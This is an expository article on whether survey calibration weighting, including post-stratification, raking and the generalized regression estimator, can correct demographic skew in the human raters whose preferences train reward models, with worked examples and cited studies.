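# Survey calibration weighting and reward models: can reweighted preference data stand for a reference population?

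## Reward models and the people whose preferences train them

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score to predict which responses people will prefer. Developers train it on choices made by human raters, then use it in their place because people are too slow and expensive to judge every response a language model produces in training. The raters are usually a small paid group, while the people who use the finished system are far more numerous and often quite different from them.

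Survey statisticians face this problem when a poll reaches too many people of one kind and too few of another. They correct the imbalance by giving some answers more weight than others. Calibration weighting, a standard way to choose the weights, changes the starting weights as little as possible while making the weighted totals of traits such as age and sex equal the known totals for the population. Whether this correction works for a reward model depends on how developers build the model.

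### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human choices and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's choice between them. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength $p$ and puts the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A response with three times its rival's strength wins three times in four. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score,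 turns the formula into

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing this loss:

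$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the network gives response $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The formula has no symbol for the rater, so a choice counts the same whoever made it.

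Even so, developers already weight their data in small ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this recipe standard. Raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The loss divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses does not count six times as much as a prompt with four. The researchers grouped the pairs to stop the network from overfitting, but dividing by the number of pairs also weights the data.

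In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Developers can also sample many responses and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling), or average the scores over a set of prompts to compare two policies. In all three uses the score is a proxy for human judgment, so a systematic error in the score carries over into the trained policy, the selected response or the comparison.

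Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a single score cannot represent both sides of a disagreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show algebraically in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that training instead fits the network to the average of the differing preference probabilities. As the data grow, independent errors around a stable target average out, but a persistent bias in one direction remains. The paper is about raters under sustained stress and offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements. The same algebra also applies to a pool with too many young people.

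### Who rates, which prompts, which responses

Preference data should represent some reference population, which can consist of people, prompts or responses. The data may represent one of these populations well and another poorly.

The InstructGPT pool is the best-known example of raters who don't match a reference population, partly because OpenAI was unusually open about who they were. The company hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each), and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. The hiring process probably matters as much as the demographics. Ouyang and colleagues chose raters partly by how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75%. This tilts the pool toward people who already shared the researchers' judgment,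 which censuses don't measure.

More recent work measures bias in the finished reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 test items, each with a preferred and a rejected response, into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound system. They checked how often 17 reward models still gave the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy fell in all 17, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. Stilted translations may account for some of the drop, since speakers of the dialect had rated an earlier set of texts from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural.

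In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the answer options of opinion-survey questions, then compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but their rankings of which groups they matched better were largely similar (a mean rank correlation of 0.67). *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a current reward model, gave identical responses higher scores on average when the prompt described a white or male person.

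None of these measurements shows that the mix of raters caused the bias. Pretraining text or the choice of prompts could produce the same patterns. Reweighting the raters can remove only the part of the bias that comes from the rater mix.

The prompts in preference data are also a selected sample. Most of InstructGPT's came from customers trying out OpenAI's models in a web interface, and for most of the project those customers were admitted from a waitlist that OpenAI had seeded with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives a rough comparison of rated prompts with real ones. Requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, scored 0.865 on a measure of diversity, against 0.751 for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. HelpSteer2, a newer dataset, was much closer to WildChat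 at 0.848, though two collections can be equally diverse and still cover different topics. Outsiders often cannot check how developers chose their prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practice, found nothing on how Anthropic chose its prompts after its 2022 paper.

Preference data also depends on the responses raters are shown, which come from particular models at a particular time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents this for a production chat system whose developers retrained the reward model with each new batch of preference data. On static chat data from batches newer than their training data, the reward models picked the preferred response only about 55 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose training included the December 2024 batch reached 74% on that batch. Users and their prompts may also have changed between batches,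 so changes in the responses may not explain the whole gap. The policy's responses also change during its own training, as it learns what scores well.

A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still have such problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built from a different model family than the policy's, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but lagged when used to guide reinforcement learning.

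In practice, preference datasets differ in several ways at once. Those compared in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) differ in prompts, response sources and the rules raters followed, so a drop in accuracy from one dataset to another has no single identifiable cause. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), structured formatting such as lists and headings matters in over 60% of the data in two collections but in under 30% of PRISM, a collection about value-laden topics. Raters in two of the three collections favored politer responses, but those in the third, which holds votes from a public comparison site, did not appear to. Weighting raters by age would leave most of these differences between datasets in place.

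### A pool of 100 raters

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 raters, 70 under 40 and 30 aged 40 or over. The two age groups are equally large in the population the system serves. All the raters see the same prompt with the same two responses, one detailed and one brief. The detailed response is preferred by 80% of younger people and 40% of older people, and the raters in each group are typical of their age group.

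Of the 100 raters, 56 younger and 12 older ones choose the detailed response, a raw share of 0.68. The population is half younger and half older, so its share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The error of 0.08 is the excess of young people in the pool (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2) multiplied by the difference in preference between the groups (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). If either were zero, there would be no error. Hiring 10,000 raters in the same proportions would give 0.68 again, with a narrower confidence interval but the same error.

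The error matters even though the detailed response wins either way, because a policy learns from the size of the score gap as well as its sign. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the raw share exactly scores the detailed response 0.75 points higher, since σ(0.75) is about 0.68. Fitting the population share would give a lead of 0.41, so using the raw share nearly doubles the reward for detail.

Age is a realistic choice of trait. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and the UK compare 28 language models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One model, Magistral Medium, came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific,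 the company that recruited the participants. They adjusted the overall ranking to census data, a simple method related to calibration, but they ranked finished models and did not train a reward model on the result.

### What surveys know about their samples

How much we can trust such an adjustment depends on how people got into the sample. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Brick and Bailey, 2024) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, positive chance of selection, called the inclusion probability. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance represents 1,000 people, and a statistician can calculate the estimate's likely error without assuming anything about who holds which opinion. In a self-selected sample, people opt in, and nobody knows their inclusion probabilities.

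A large sample does not make up for this. Beaumont (2020), in *Are probability surveys bound to disappear for the production of official statistics?*, recalls the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which gathered over two million responses before the 1936 presidential election and predicted a convincing win for Alfred Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won overwhelmingly. The magazine's respondents were mainly its own subscribers and owners of cars and telephones. Probability surveys also fall short of the ideal in practice, because most people contacted now decline to answer. Rater pools are even further from it, because people sign up for the work and the company then screens them.

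Survey statistics and machine learning use the word "calibration" differently. Survey statisticians use it to mean adjusting weights to match known totals. Särndal (2008), in *The calibration approach in survey theory and practice*, notes that several national statistical agencies have written their own software for this, usually taking the totals from administrative registers. In machine learning, the word mostly means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so events predicted with probability 0.7 should happen 70% of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses this second meaning and reports an average gap of 0.074 between a reward's predicted probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers, compared with 0.141 for a rival method.

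A reward model that predicts 0.68 for the pair above has perfect probability calibration for the 100 raters but is still wrong about the population. From here on, "calibration" alone means survey calibration.

### The proposal to weight raters

A survey office would adjust the 0.68 by giving each older rater more weight and each younger rater less, until each group carried half the total, and would report 0.60. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, suggested that machine-learning researchers test whether such weights also improve models trained on human labels. Their argument is based on selection bias, which arises when the traits that lead people to take up rating work also influence the answers they give. Their example is a keen cyclist, who may be more likely both to volunteer to label photos of blocked bike lanes and to see a violation in them.

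Eckman and colleagues cautioned that weights can help only if the developer has recorded the traits that affect both whether people take part and how they answer, and that some online workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. They left open whether the reference population should be the people who use a model or everyone it affects. They also noted that a survey estimates a population figure, while a developer collects labels so that a network can predict labels for cases nobody has rated.

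Because of that difference, the proposal covers two separate uses of weights, one of which is to correct an average. Suppose a developer compares two policies by their mean reward-model score on a test set with too many programming questions. Weights can restore the right mix of prompts without changing the reward model. Survey weights are designed to estimate population averages like this one, but they cannot fix scores that are themselves wrong.

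The other use of the weights is in training. The developer multiplies each preference pair's term in the loss by the weight of the rater who made the choice, so an older rater's pair has more influence on the parameters. The trained network will then score prompts and responses that no rater saw. Matching the age totals ensures that the weighted pool has the right share of older people, but not that the network's scores will match those of a network trained on a balanced pool.

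## The calibration estimator in survey sampling

Survey weighting theory starts from a finite list of people who each have a fixed answer. Suppose the system in the example has 10,000 users, half of them under 40, and every user has a settled preference between the detailed response and the brief one. Let $y_k$ be 1 if user $k$ prefers the detailed response and 0 if not. The developer wants the total over the whole population $U$,

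$$t_y = \sum_{k\in U} y_k,$$

or the share of users, which is $t_y$ divided by 10,000. Nothing about the users is random here. Chance comes in only when the developer draws a sample, and statisticians call reasoning on that basis alone design-based inference.

### One over the inclusion probability

Suppose the developer draws the raters at random from the user list, taking 70 of the 5,000 younger users and 30 of the 5,000 older ones. A younger user's inclusion probability, $\pi_k$, is 70/5,000 = 0.014, and an older user's is 0.006. The design weight $d_k = 1/\pi_k$ is therefore about 71.4 for a younger rater and 166.7 for an older one. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which takes its name from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, adds up the answers in the sample $s$ with these weights:

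$$\hat t_y = \sum_{k\in s} d_k\, y_k$$

If 56 younger and 12 older raters choose the detailed response, the estimated number of users who prefer it is 56/0.014 + 12/0.006 = 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000, a share of 0.60, compared with a raw share of 0.68. The developer oversampled younger users on purpose and knows by how much, so the weights can correct for this.

To see that this works in general, let $I_k$ be 1 if user $k$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The sum over the sample is then a sum over the whole population, in which only the $I_k$ are random, and the average value of $I_k$ over repeated draws is $\pi_k$:

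$$\mathbb{E}(\hat t_y) = \sum_{k\in U} \mathbb{E}(I_k)\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k\in U} \pi_k\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = t_y$$

An older user who enters the sample in 6 of 1,000 draws counts as 166.7 people in those draws and as zero in the other 994, so she counts as one person on average. In *Sampling from Finite Populations*, Montaquila and Kalton derive the weight from the requirement that this average be one. A person selected with probability $\pi_k$ and given weight $w$ when selected contributes $\pi_k w$ people on average, which equals one only if $w = 1/\pi_k$.

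The proof assumes nothing about how preferences are distributed in the population, but it requires every inclusion probability to be above zero, because a person who can never be sampled contributes nothing to the estimate on average, whatever weights the others get.

Unbiasedness is a property of the average over all the samples the developer could have drawn. Any one sample can miss, and Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give the variance that measures by how much. For a total it is

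$$V(\hat t_y) = \sum_{k\in U}\sum_{l\in U} (\pi_{kl} - \pi_k\pi_l)\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}\,\frac{y_l}{\pi_l},$$

where $\pi_{kl}$ is the chance that users $k$ and $l$ both enter the sample, and $\pi_{kk}$ is just $\pi_k$. The answers themselves appear in this formula, so large answers with small inclusion probabilities can make the estimate very unstable. Calibration reduces this variance by replacing the answers with something smaller.

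### Matching the known totals

Even a properly random sample differs a little from its population. Suppose the developer draws 100 users with equal probability, so that each has a design weight of 100, and happens to get 55 younger and 45 older ones. The weighted sample then contains 5,500 younger users, but the user list has 5,000. Younger users like detail more, so the estimate for the detailed response is probably too high. Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2023), in *Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics*, call this a random distortion because it averages to zero over repeated draws. They contrast it with the systematic distortion that arises when some kinds of people decline to answer. The inventors of calibration first presented it as a correction for random distortion.

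Jean-Claude Deville worked at INSEE, the French statistical office, and Carl-Erik Särndal at the Université de Montréal and Statistics Sweden. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, set out the general problem in a Statistics Sweden report, and their journal article of 1992 made it famous. Each sampled person has a list $x_k$ of auxiliary variables, such as an indicator for being under 40, and the statistician knows the population totals $t_x$ of those variables. The task is to find new weights $w_k$ that satisfy the calibration equations

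$$\sum_{k\in s} w_k\, x_k = t_x$$

while staying as close as possible to the design weights. Usually a great many sets of weights satisfy the equations. Closeness picks out one of them, and it also preserves most of what is good about the design weights, which are the ones that make the estimate unbiased.

The simplest measure of closeness is a chi-square distance, $\sum_s (w_k-d_k)^2/(2d_k)$. Dividing by $d_k$ makes a change of 10 cost less on a weight of 200 than on a weight of 20. To minimize the distance subject to the equations, attach a list of Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$, one for each auxiliary variable:

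$$\sum_{k\in s} \frac{(w_k-d_k)^2}{2d_k} \;-\; \lambda^\top\Big(\sum_{k\in s} w_k x_k - t_x\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero gives $(w_k - d_k)/d_k = x_k^\top\lambda$, and so

$$w_k = d_k\,(1 + x_k^\top\lambda).$$

Every design weight gets multiplied by a factor near one, and the factor depends only on the person's auxiliary variables. It remains to find $\lambda$. Putting these weights into the calibration equations, and writing $\hat t_x = \sum_s d_k x_k$ for the totals that the design weights give, yields

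$$\lambda = T^{-1}(t_x - \hat t_x), \qquad T = \sum_{k\in s} d_k\, x_k x_k^\top.$$

If the design weights already reproduce the known totals, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, multiplying each answer by its new weight and adding up gives

$$\sum_{k\in s} w_k y_k = \hat t_y + (t_x - \hat t_x)^\top \hat B, \qquad \hat B = T^{-1}\sum_{k\in s} d_k\, x_k y_k.$$

The coefficients $\hat B$ come from a weighted least-squares regression of the answers on the auxiliary variables. The whole expression is the generalized regression estimator, which survey statisticians already knew well. It corrects the Horvitz-Thompson estimate by adding, for each auxiliary variable, the shortfall in its estimated total times its regression coefficient.

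In the sample of 55 younger and 45 older users, suppose 44 of the younger ones (80%) and 18 of the older ones (40%) prefer the detailed response. The design weights give an estimate of 6,200 users who prefer it. The regression coefficients are the two group shares, 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted sample has 500 too many younger users and 500 too few older users, so the correction is −500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.4 = −200, and the calibrated estimate is 6,000.

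Särndal and others had derived the same estimator differently in the 1970s. They used a regression to predict everyone's answer from the auxiliary variables, added up the predictions over the population, and corrected the total by adding the weighted prediction errors from the sample. (A more flexible learned model can replace the regression.) Särndal (2023), in *Comments on "Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics"*, remembers his "momentary surprise" on noticing that the weights implied by this estimator reproduced the known totals exactly. It was obvious on a second look, and he gave it little attention at the time. He and Deville later started from this property and asked which other weights had it.

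The formula for $w_k$ does not include the answers $y_k$, so a statistical office can compute one set of weights and use it for every question in the survey. A developer whose raters all judged the same 500 prompts could likewise use one set of rater weights to estimate the population's preference on each prompt.

Skinner's *Calibration Weighting And Non-Sampling Errors* gives a real example with a single auxiliary variable, from a British survey of opticians. The survey estimated that opticians carried out 1.579 million publicly funded sight tests in one quarter of 1993–94, but payment records showed 1.672 million. Multiplying every optician's weight by 1.059 makes the estimate match the records. It also raises the estimate of private tests, for which no records exist, from 1.578 to about 1.67 million. This is ratio estimation, a special case of the chi-square solution if the distance gives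 opticians different importance according to how many tests they do.

### Post-stratification and raking

Deville and Särndal's second step was to let the statistician choose other measures of distance. For a wide class of them the solution keeps the same shape,

$$w_k = d_k\,F(x_k^\top\lambda),$$

with a function $F$ that equals one at zero and has slope one there. The chi-square distance gives $F(u) = 1+u$. An entropy distance, $\sum_s [\,w_k\log(w_k/d_k) - w_k + d_k\,]$, has the derivative $\log(w_k/d_k)$. Setting this equal to $x_k^\top\lambda$ gives $F(u) = e^u$, and the weights that result are the raking weights.

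With one categorical variable, the choice makes no difference. Everyone in a group has the same auxiliary variables and so gets the same factor, which the calibration equation fixes at the group's known total divided by its total under the design weights. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. The correction of the original pool from 0.68 to 0.60 was post-stratification by age. Everyone started at weight 1, so younger raters get a weight of 50/70 = 0.71 and older raters get 50/30 = 1.67. The arithmetic works for any pool, but the theory's guarantees hold only if the starting weights are true design weights.

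With two or more variables, a statistician can treat every combination as its own group if the population count for each combination is known and the sample has enough people in it. Deville and Särndal list several reasons why this often fails. Age counts may come from one government file and occupation counts from another, with no file that holds both. Some combinations may have no one in the sample. The totals may also come from a large survey that measures each variable well but the combinations poorly, as was the case even for the French employment survey, with about 130,000 people. The statistician then matches only the margins, which are the totals for each variable separately.

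W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published a way to do this in 1940, in connection with that year's US census. Their method scales the weights to correct the first margin, then scales them again to correct the second. The second step usually throws the first margin off a little, so the method repeats both steps.

Suppose the developer also knows which of the 100 raters have a university degree: 45 of the 70 younger raters and 15 of the 30 older ones. In the population, the two age groups are the same size and 40% of people have a degree. The first age step multiplies the younger raters' weights by 50/70 and the older raters' weights by 50/30. Raters with degrees now have 57.1 of the 100 points of weight, but the target is 40, so the degree step multiplies their weights by 0.7 and everyone else's by 1.4.

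| Weighted total after | Younger, degree | Younger, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| First age step | 32.1 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| First degree step | 22.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| Second age step | 23.7 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Second degree step | 23.5 | 26.5 | 16.5 | 33.5 |

After the first degree step, the younger raters hold 47.5 points instead of 50. After the second they hold 49.95, and further rounds change each cell by less than 0.05. Dividing each cell by its number of raters gives the weight per rater: 0.52 for a younger rater with a degree, 1.06 for a younger one without, 1.10 for an older one with a degree and 2.23 for an older one without. Being older multiplies a rater's weight by 2.11, with or without a degree, and lacking a degree multiplies it by 2.03 at either age. Each factor is constant because the weights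 have an exponential form, and $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$.

Raking preserves the odds ratio between age and education. Among the 100 raters, the odds of having a degree are 1.8 times as high for the younger group as for the older, and they are still 1.8 times as high after raking, because the factors that scale whole rows and columns cancel out of the ratio. The two margins contain no information about how age and education are associated, so the association in the weighted table comes from the raters.

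Deming and Stephan wanted the table that minimizes a chi-square distance. They wrote down the correct equations for it, but apparently believed that their repeated scaling would converge to the solution. Stephan showed in 1942 that it does not, as *Disaggregating Input–Output Tables by the Multidimensional RAS Method* (2017) recounts. For the 100 raters, solving the chi-square equations gives cells of 20.5, 29.5, 19.5 and 30.5, which match both margins exactly and differ from the raked cells by three points each.

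Statisticians did not settle what raking minimizes until the late 1960s. According to *Auxiliary information* (2018), a history and analysis of the method, Ireland and Kullback proved in 1968 that raking converges to the one table that meets the margins and has the smallest relative entropy to the starting table. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970) gave a simpler, geometric proof of convergence. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, so convergence can be slow for awkward tables. Deville and Särndal estimated that scaling one margin at a time might need 15 to 20 rounds, while Newton's method, applied to all the equations together, needs three to five. Practitioners often stopped raking after two rounds.

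The chi-square form of $F$ can produce negative weights. If only 5% of the population had a degree, it would give each younger rater with a degree a weight of about −0.08, so a vote from such a rater for the detailed response would lower its estimated support. The exponential form avoids negative weights but can produce very large ones. Deville and Särndal therefore also proposed versions that keep the ratio of new to old weight between two limits that the statistician sets. If the limits are tight, there may be no solution.

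### Why the choice of distance fades in large samples

Deville and Särndal proved that, in large samples, all these estimators behave like the generalized regression estimator. As a probability sample grows, the design-weighted totals approach the known totals, so the adjustment $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for a sample of size $n$. Near zero, every permitted $F$ equals $1+u$ up to an error of order $u^2$. Two calibration estimators of a population share therefore differ by order $1/n$, while their sampling errors are of order $1/\sqrt n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $1/n$ is one part in ten thousand and $1/\sqrt n$ is one part in a hundred.

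Their simulations agreed with the theory. The choice of $F$ sometimes changed individual cells considerably but hardly affected the variance of the overall estimate. They concluded that a statistician might as well choose $F$ by convenience and by whether the weights look sensible. Mohl and Singh (1996), in *Understanding calibration estimators in survey sampling*, compared the methods on a real dataset and found that the methods behaved much like regression when the limits on the weights were loose, but differed when the limits were tight.

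Adding raters from the same source would not shrink the three-point gap between the chi-square cells and the raked cells in the pool of 100. The theorem relies on the starting weights being right on average, so that the needed adjustment shrinks as the sample grows. A pool that is always 70% younger raters and 60% graduates needs the same adjustment factors at 100,000 raters as at 100, so the gap stays the same.

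### Linear answers and residuals

The property that makes calibration useful takes one line to prove. Suppose every person's answer is an exact linear function of the auxiliary variables, $y_k = x_k^\top\beta$ for some fixed coefficients $\beta$. Then for any weights that satisfy the calibration equations,

$$\sum_{k\in s} w_k y_k = \Big(\sum_{k\in s} w_k x_k\Big)^{\!\top}\beta = t_x^\top\beta = t_y.$$

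The estimate is exactly right in every sample, however lopsided, and whatever distance the statistician used. Nobody needs to know $\beta$ either.

Real answers are never like this. A choice between two responses is 0 or 1, and people of the same age and education choose differently. Write each answer as a linear part plus a residual, $y_k = x_k^\top B + E_k$, where $B$ comes from the regression a statistician would run with data on the entire population. The linear part drops out of the error, which leaves

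$$\sum_{k\in s} w_k y_k - t_y = \sum_{k\in s} w_k E_k - \sum_{k\in U} E_k.$$

All the error in a calibrated estimate is error in estimating the total of the residuals. In large samples its variance is the Horvitz-Thompson variance with each answer $y_k$ replaced by its residual $E_k$:

$$V \approx \sum_{k\in U}\sum_{l\in U} (\pi_{kl}-\pi_k\pi_l)\,\frac{E_k}{\pi_k}\,\frac{E_l}{\pi_l}$$

How much calibration helps therefore depends on how well the auxiliary variables predict the answers. In the population of 10,000 users, 60% prefer the detailed response, so the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Within age groups, the variance is 0.16 among younger users and 0.24 among older ones, or 0.20 on average. For a simple random sample of 100, calibrating on age reduces the standard error of the estimated share from about 0.049 to 0.045. This gain is worthwhile, equivalent to hiring 20 more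 raters, but small given that 80% of younger users and only 40% of older ones prefer the detailed response. The unweighted pool in the original example was off by 0.08. Removing an error like that is a different and much more ambitious task than the one for which Deville and Särndal proved their results.

Residuals also show when matching the margins is good enough. Suppose 36 of the 45 younger graduates choose the detailed response, as do 20 of the 25 younger non-graduates and 6 of the 15 older raters in each education group. Support is then 80% among younger raters and 40% among older raters, regardless of degree, and the raked weights and the chi-square weights both give exactly 0.60. Suppose instead that all 12 older raters who chose the detailed response are graduates. Support is then 80% in three of the cells and zero among older people without a degree. No sum of an age effect and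 a degree effect fits this pattern, and raking gives 0.53 while the chi-square weights give 0.56.

Which of these is nearer the truth depends on how many people in the population are older and have no degree, which the margins don't determine. If age and education were unrelated in the population, this group would make up 30% of it and the right answer would be 0.56. If age and education were associated as they are among the raters, the group would make up 33.5% and raking would be right. For probability samples, where the association in the sample is a fair estimate of the one in the population, Deville and Särndal found that using the margins alone usually loses little precision. Strong interactions like the one in this example are an exception.

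More generally, nonlinear relations leave larger residuals and so a larger variance. Ardilly and colleagues mention a later method, model calibration, which lets the statistician use a nonlinear model. But it requires the auxiliary variables for every individual in the population, and most household surveys have only their totals.

### What the guarantee rests on

The design-based guarantee is that a calibrated estimate from a large sample has negligible bias and a variance that the statistician can estimate from the sample. This guarantee depends on four conditions.

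- Everyone in the population has an inclusion probability that is above zero, and the statistician knows it for those sampled. Dagdoug and Haziza give web surveys as an example of failure, since households without internet access have no chance of selection. Estimating the variance also requires that every pair of people could have been selected together. Taking every hundredth name from a list breaks this second condition, because neighbors on the list can never both be in the sample.
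- The population and its answers stay fixed, and the survey records them fully and correctly. Särndal is frank that the 1992 theory assumed ideal conditions: everyone sampled responds, and there are no other survey errors. A user who would choose the brief response on Monday and the detailed one on Tuesday has no single $y_k$.
- The known totals are correct, and they measure the same thing as the variable in the sample.
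- The sample is large, especially compared with the number of auxiliary variables.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Skinner describes an attempt to estimate British unemployment by calibrating a labor force survey to the official count of people claiming unemployment benefit. Calibration would have cut the variance by 35%. But some claimants did not report their claims in the survey, so the weighting corrected for the shortfall as if it were sampling error and gave too much weight to those who did. The resulting estimate could be 12% too high, an error far larger than the gain in precision. A developer who matched raters' self-reported education to census figures would face the same risk if raters and census-takers counted different qualifications as a degree.

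The fourth condition concerns both bias and the number of auxiliary variables. Unlike the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the calibrated estimator is slightly biased, because its regression coefficients are estimated from the same sample. This bias shrinks faster than the standard error, so it is negligible in a large sample. Using too many auxiliary variables is the greater danger. Skinner notes that this can increase the variance. *Model Assisted Data Integration* (2026) warns that the usual variance estimate can also be much too low, because a regression with many variables fits the sample better than it fits the population. With 100 raters, matching age, education, region, sex, income and politics at once could make the estimate less precise while narrowing the reported margin of error.

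The guarantee does not require a correct model of the answers. If the regression inside the estimator describes badly why people prefer one response to another, the estimate has a larger variance than it would with a better model. In a large sample it will still be close to the true total, because the design weights are right whatever the answers are. When Särndal and two colleagues published an early version of the estimator in 1976, the statistician Fred Smith asked why, if they trusted a regression model enough to build the estimator on it, they judged the result by the random draw instead of by the model. Särndal eventually answered that the method benefits from the model but does not depend on it being true. The random draw protects against a false model, but only because the statistician set the inclusion probabilities and knows them. Nobody knows them for raters who signed up on their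 own.

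## When weighting corrects a self-selected sample

Nobody knows volunteers' inclusion probabilities, so a developer who weights their responses has to make assumptions about why they signed up. If those assumptions are wrong, the weighted pool can match the population on age and still give the wrong share of people who prefer a given response.

### Ignorable selection and overlap

The main assumption is ignorable selection: among people with the same auxiliary variables, taking part is unrelated to the answer. Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, a paper on survey weighting, write it as

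$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp R \mid X,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $R$ is 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, $X$ is the list of auxiliary variables, and the double symbol means "is independent of". With age as the only auxiliary variable, older people who become raters must like detail as often as older people who don't. The pool can contain far too many young people without violating this. Each age group's raters then give a fair estimate for their own group, and the weights combine the groups in the right proportions. The correction from 0.68 to 0.60 relied on exactly this assumption, because the example stipulated that the raters were typical of their age.

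Calibration also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the reference population had some chance of becoming a rater. None of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey was 65 or older, and weighting can't fix that because there are no raters in that age group to weight. The developer could merge that group with people aged 40 to 64, but that assumes the two groups answer alike.

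Combining even a few traits can produce more cells than a small sample can fill. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. The million profiles filled all 204 cells formed by those traits, but 100 raters would leave at least 104 empty. Raking can hide these gaps because the weights may match every margin even when a cell is empty. The estimate for the missing people then assumes that the effects of their separate traits are additive.

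A developer also cannot safely fill an empty cell by asking a language model to answer as the missing people would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models demographic profiles and compared the models' ratings of texts with those of real raters. The profiles tended to move the models' ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

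### When older volunteers are unusual

People who sign up to compare chatbot responses for pay may well mind long responses less than other people do. Suppose that 55% of older volunteers prefer the detailed response, compared with 40% of older people in the population, while younger volunteers are still typical of younger people. The raw share in the pool is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.725. Weighting by age gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675. The true population share is still 0.60, so weighting reduces the error from 0.125 to 0.075. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the weighted share would score the detailed response 0.73 points higher than the other response, while one fitted to the population share would score it 0.41 points higher.

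The developer cannot see this in the data, because the pool contains only older volunteers, 55% of whom like detail. The developer cannot infer the 40% from anything recorded about them.

To find what determines the leftover error, take the residual $E_k$ from the earlier regression, which is the part of user $k$'s answer that the auxiliary variables leave unexplained in the full population. Scale the weights so that they add up to the population size $N$. If the regression includes a constant, the residuals average zero over the population, and the error in the calibrated share is

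$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in U} R_k w_k E_k = \operatorname{Cov}(R_k w_k,\,E_k).$$

The bias is the covariance between weighted participation and the unexplained part of the answer, averaged over the ways people might have come to take part. An unmeasured trait causes bias only if it is related to both participation and that part of the answer, as a liking for long texts is here. A trait that affects people's answers but not whether they join adds noise, which shrinks as the pool grows.

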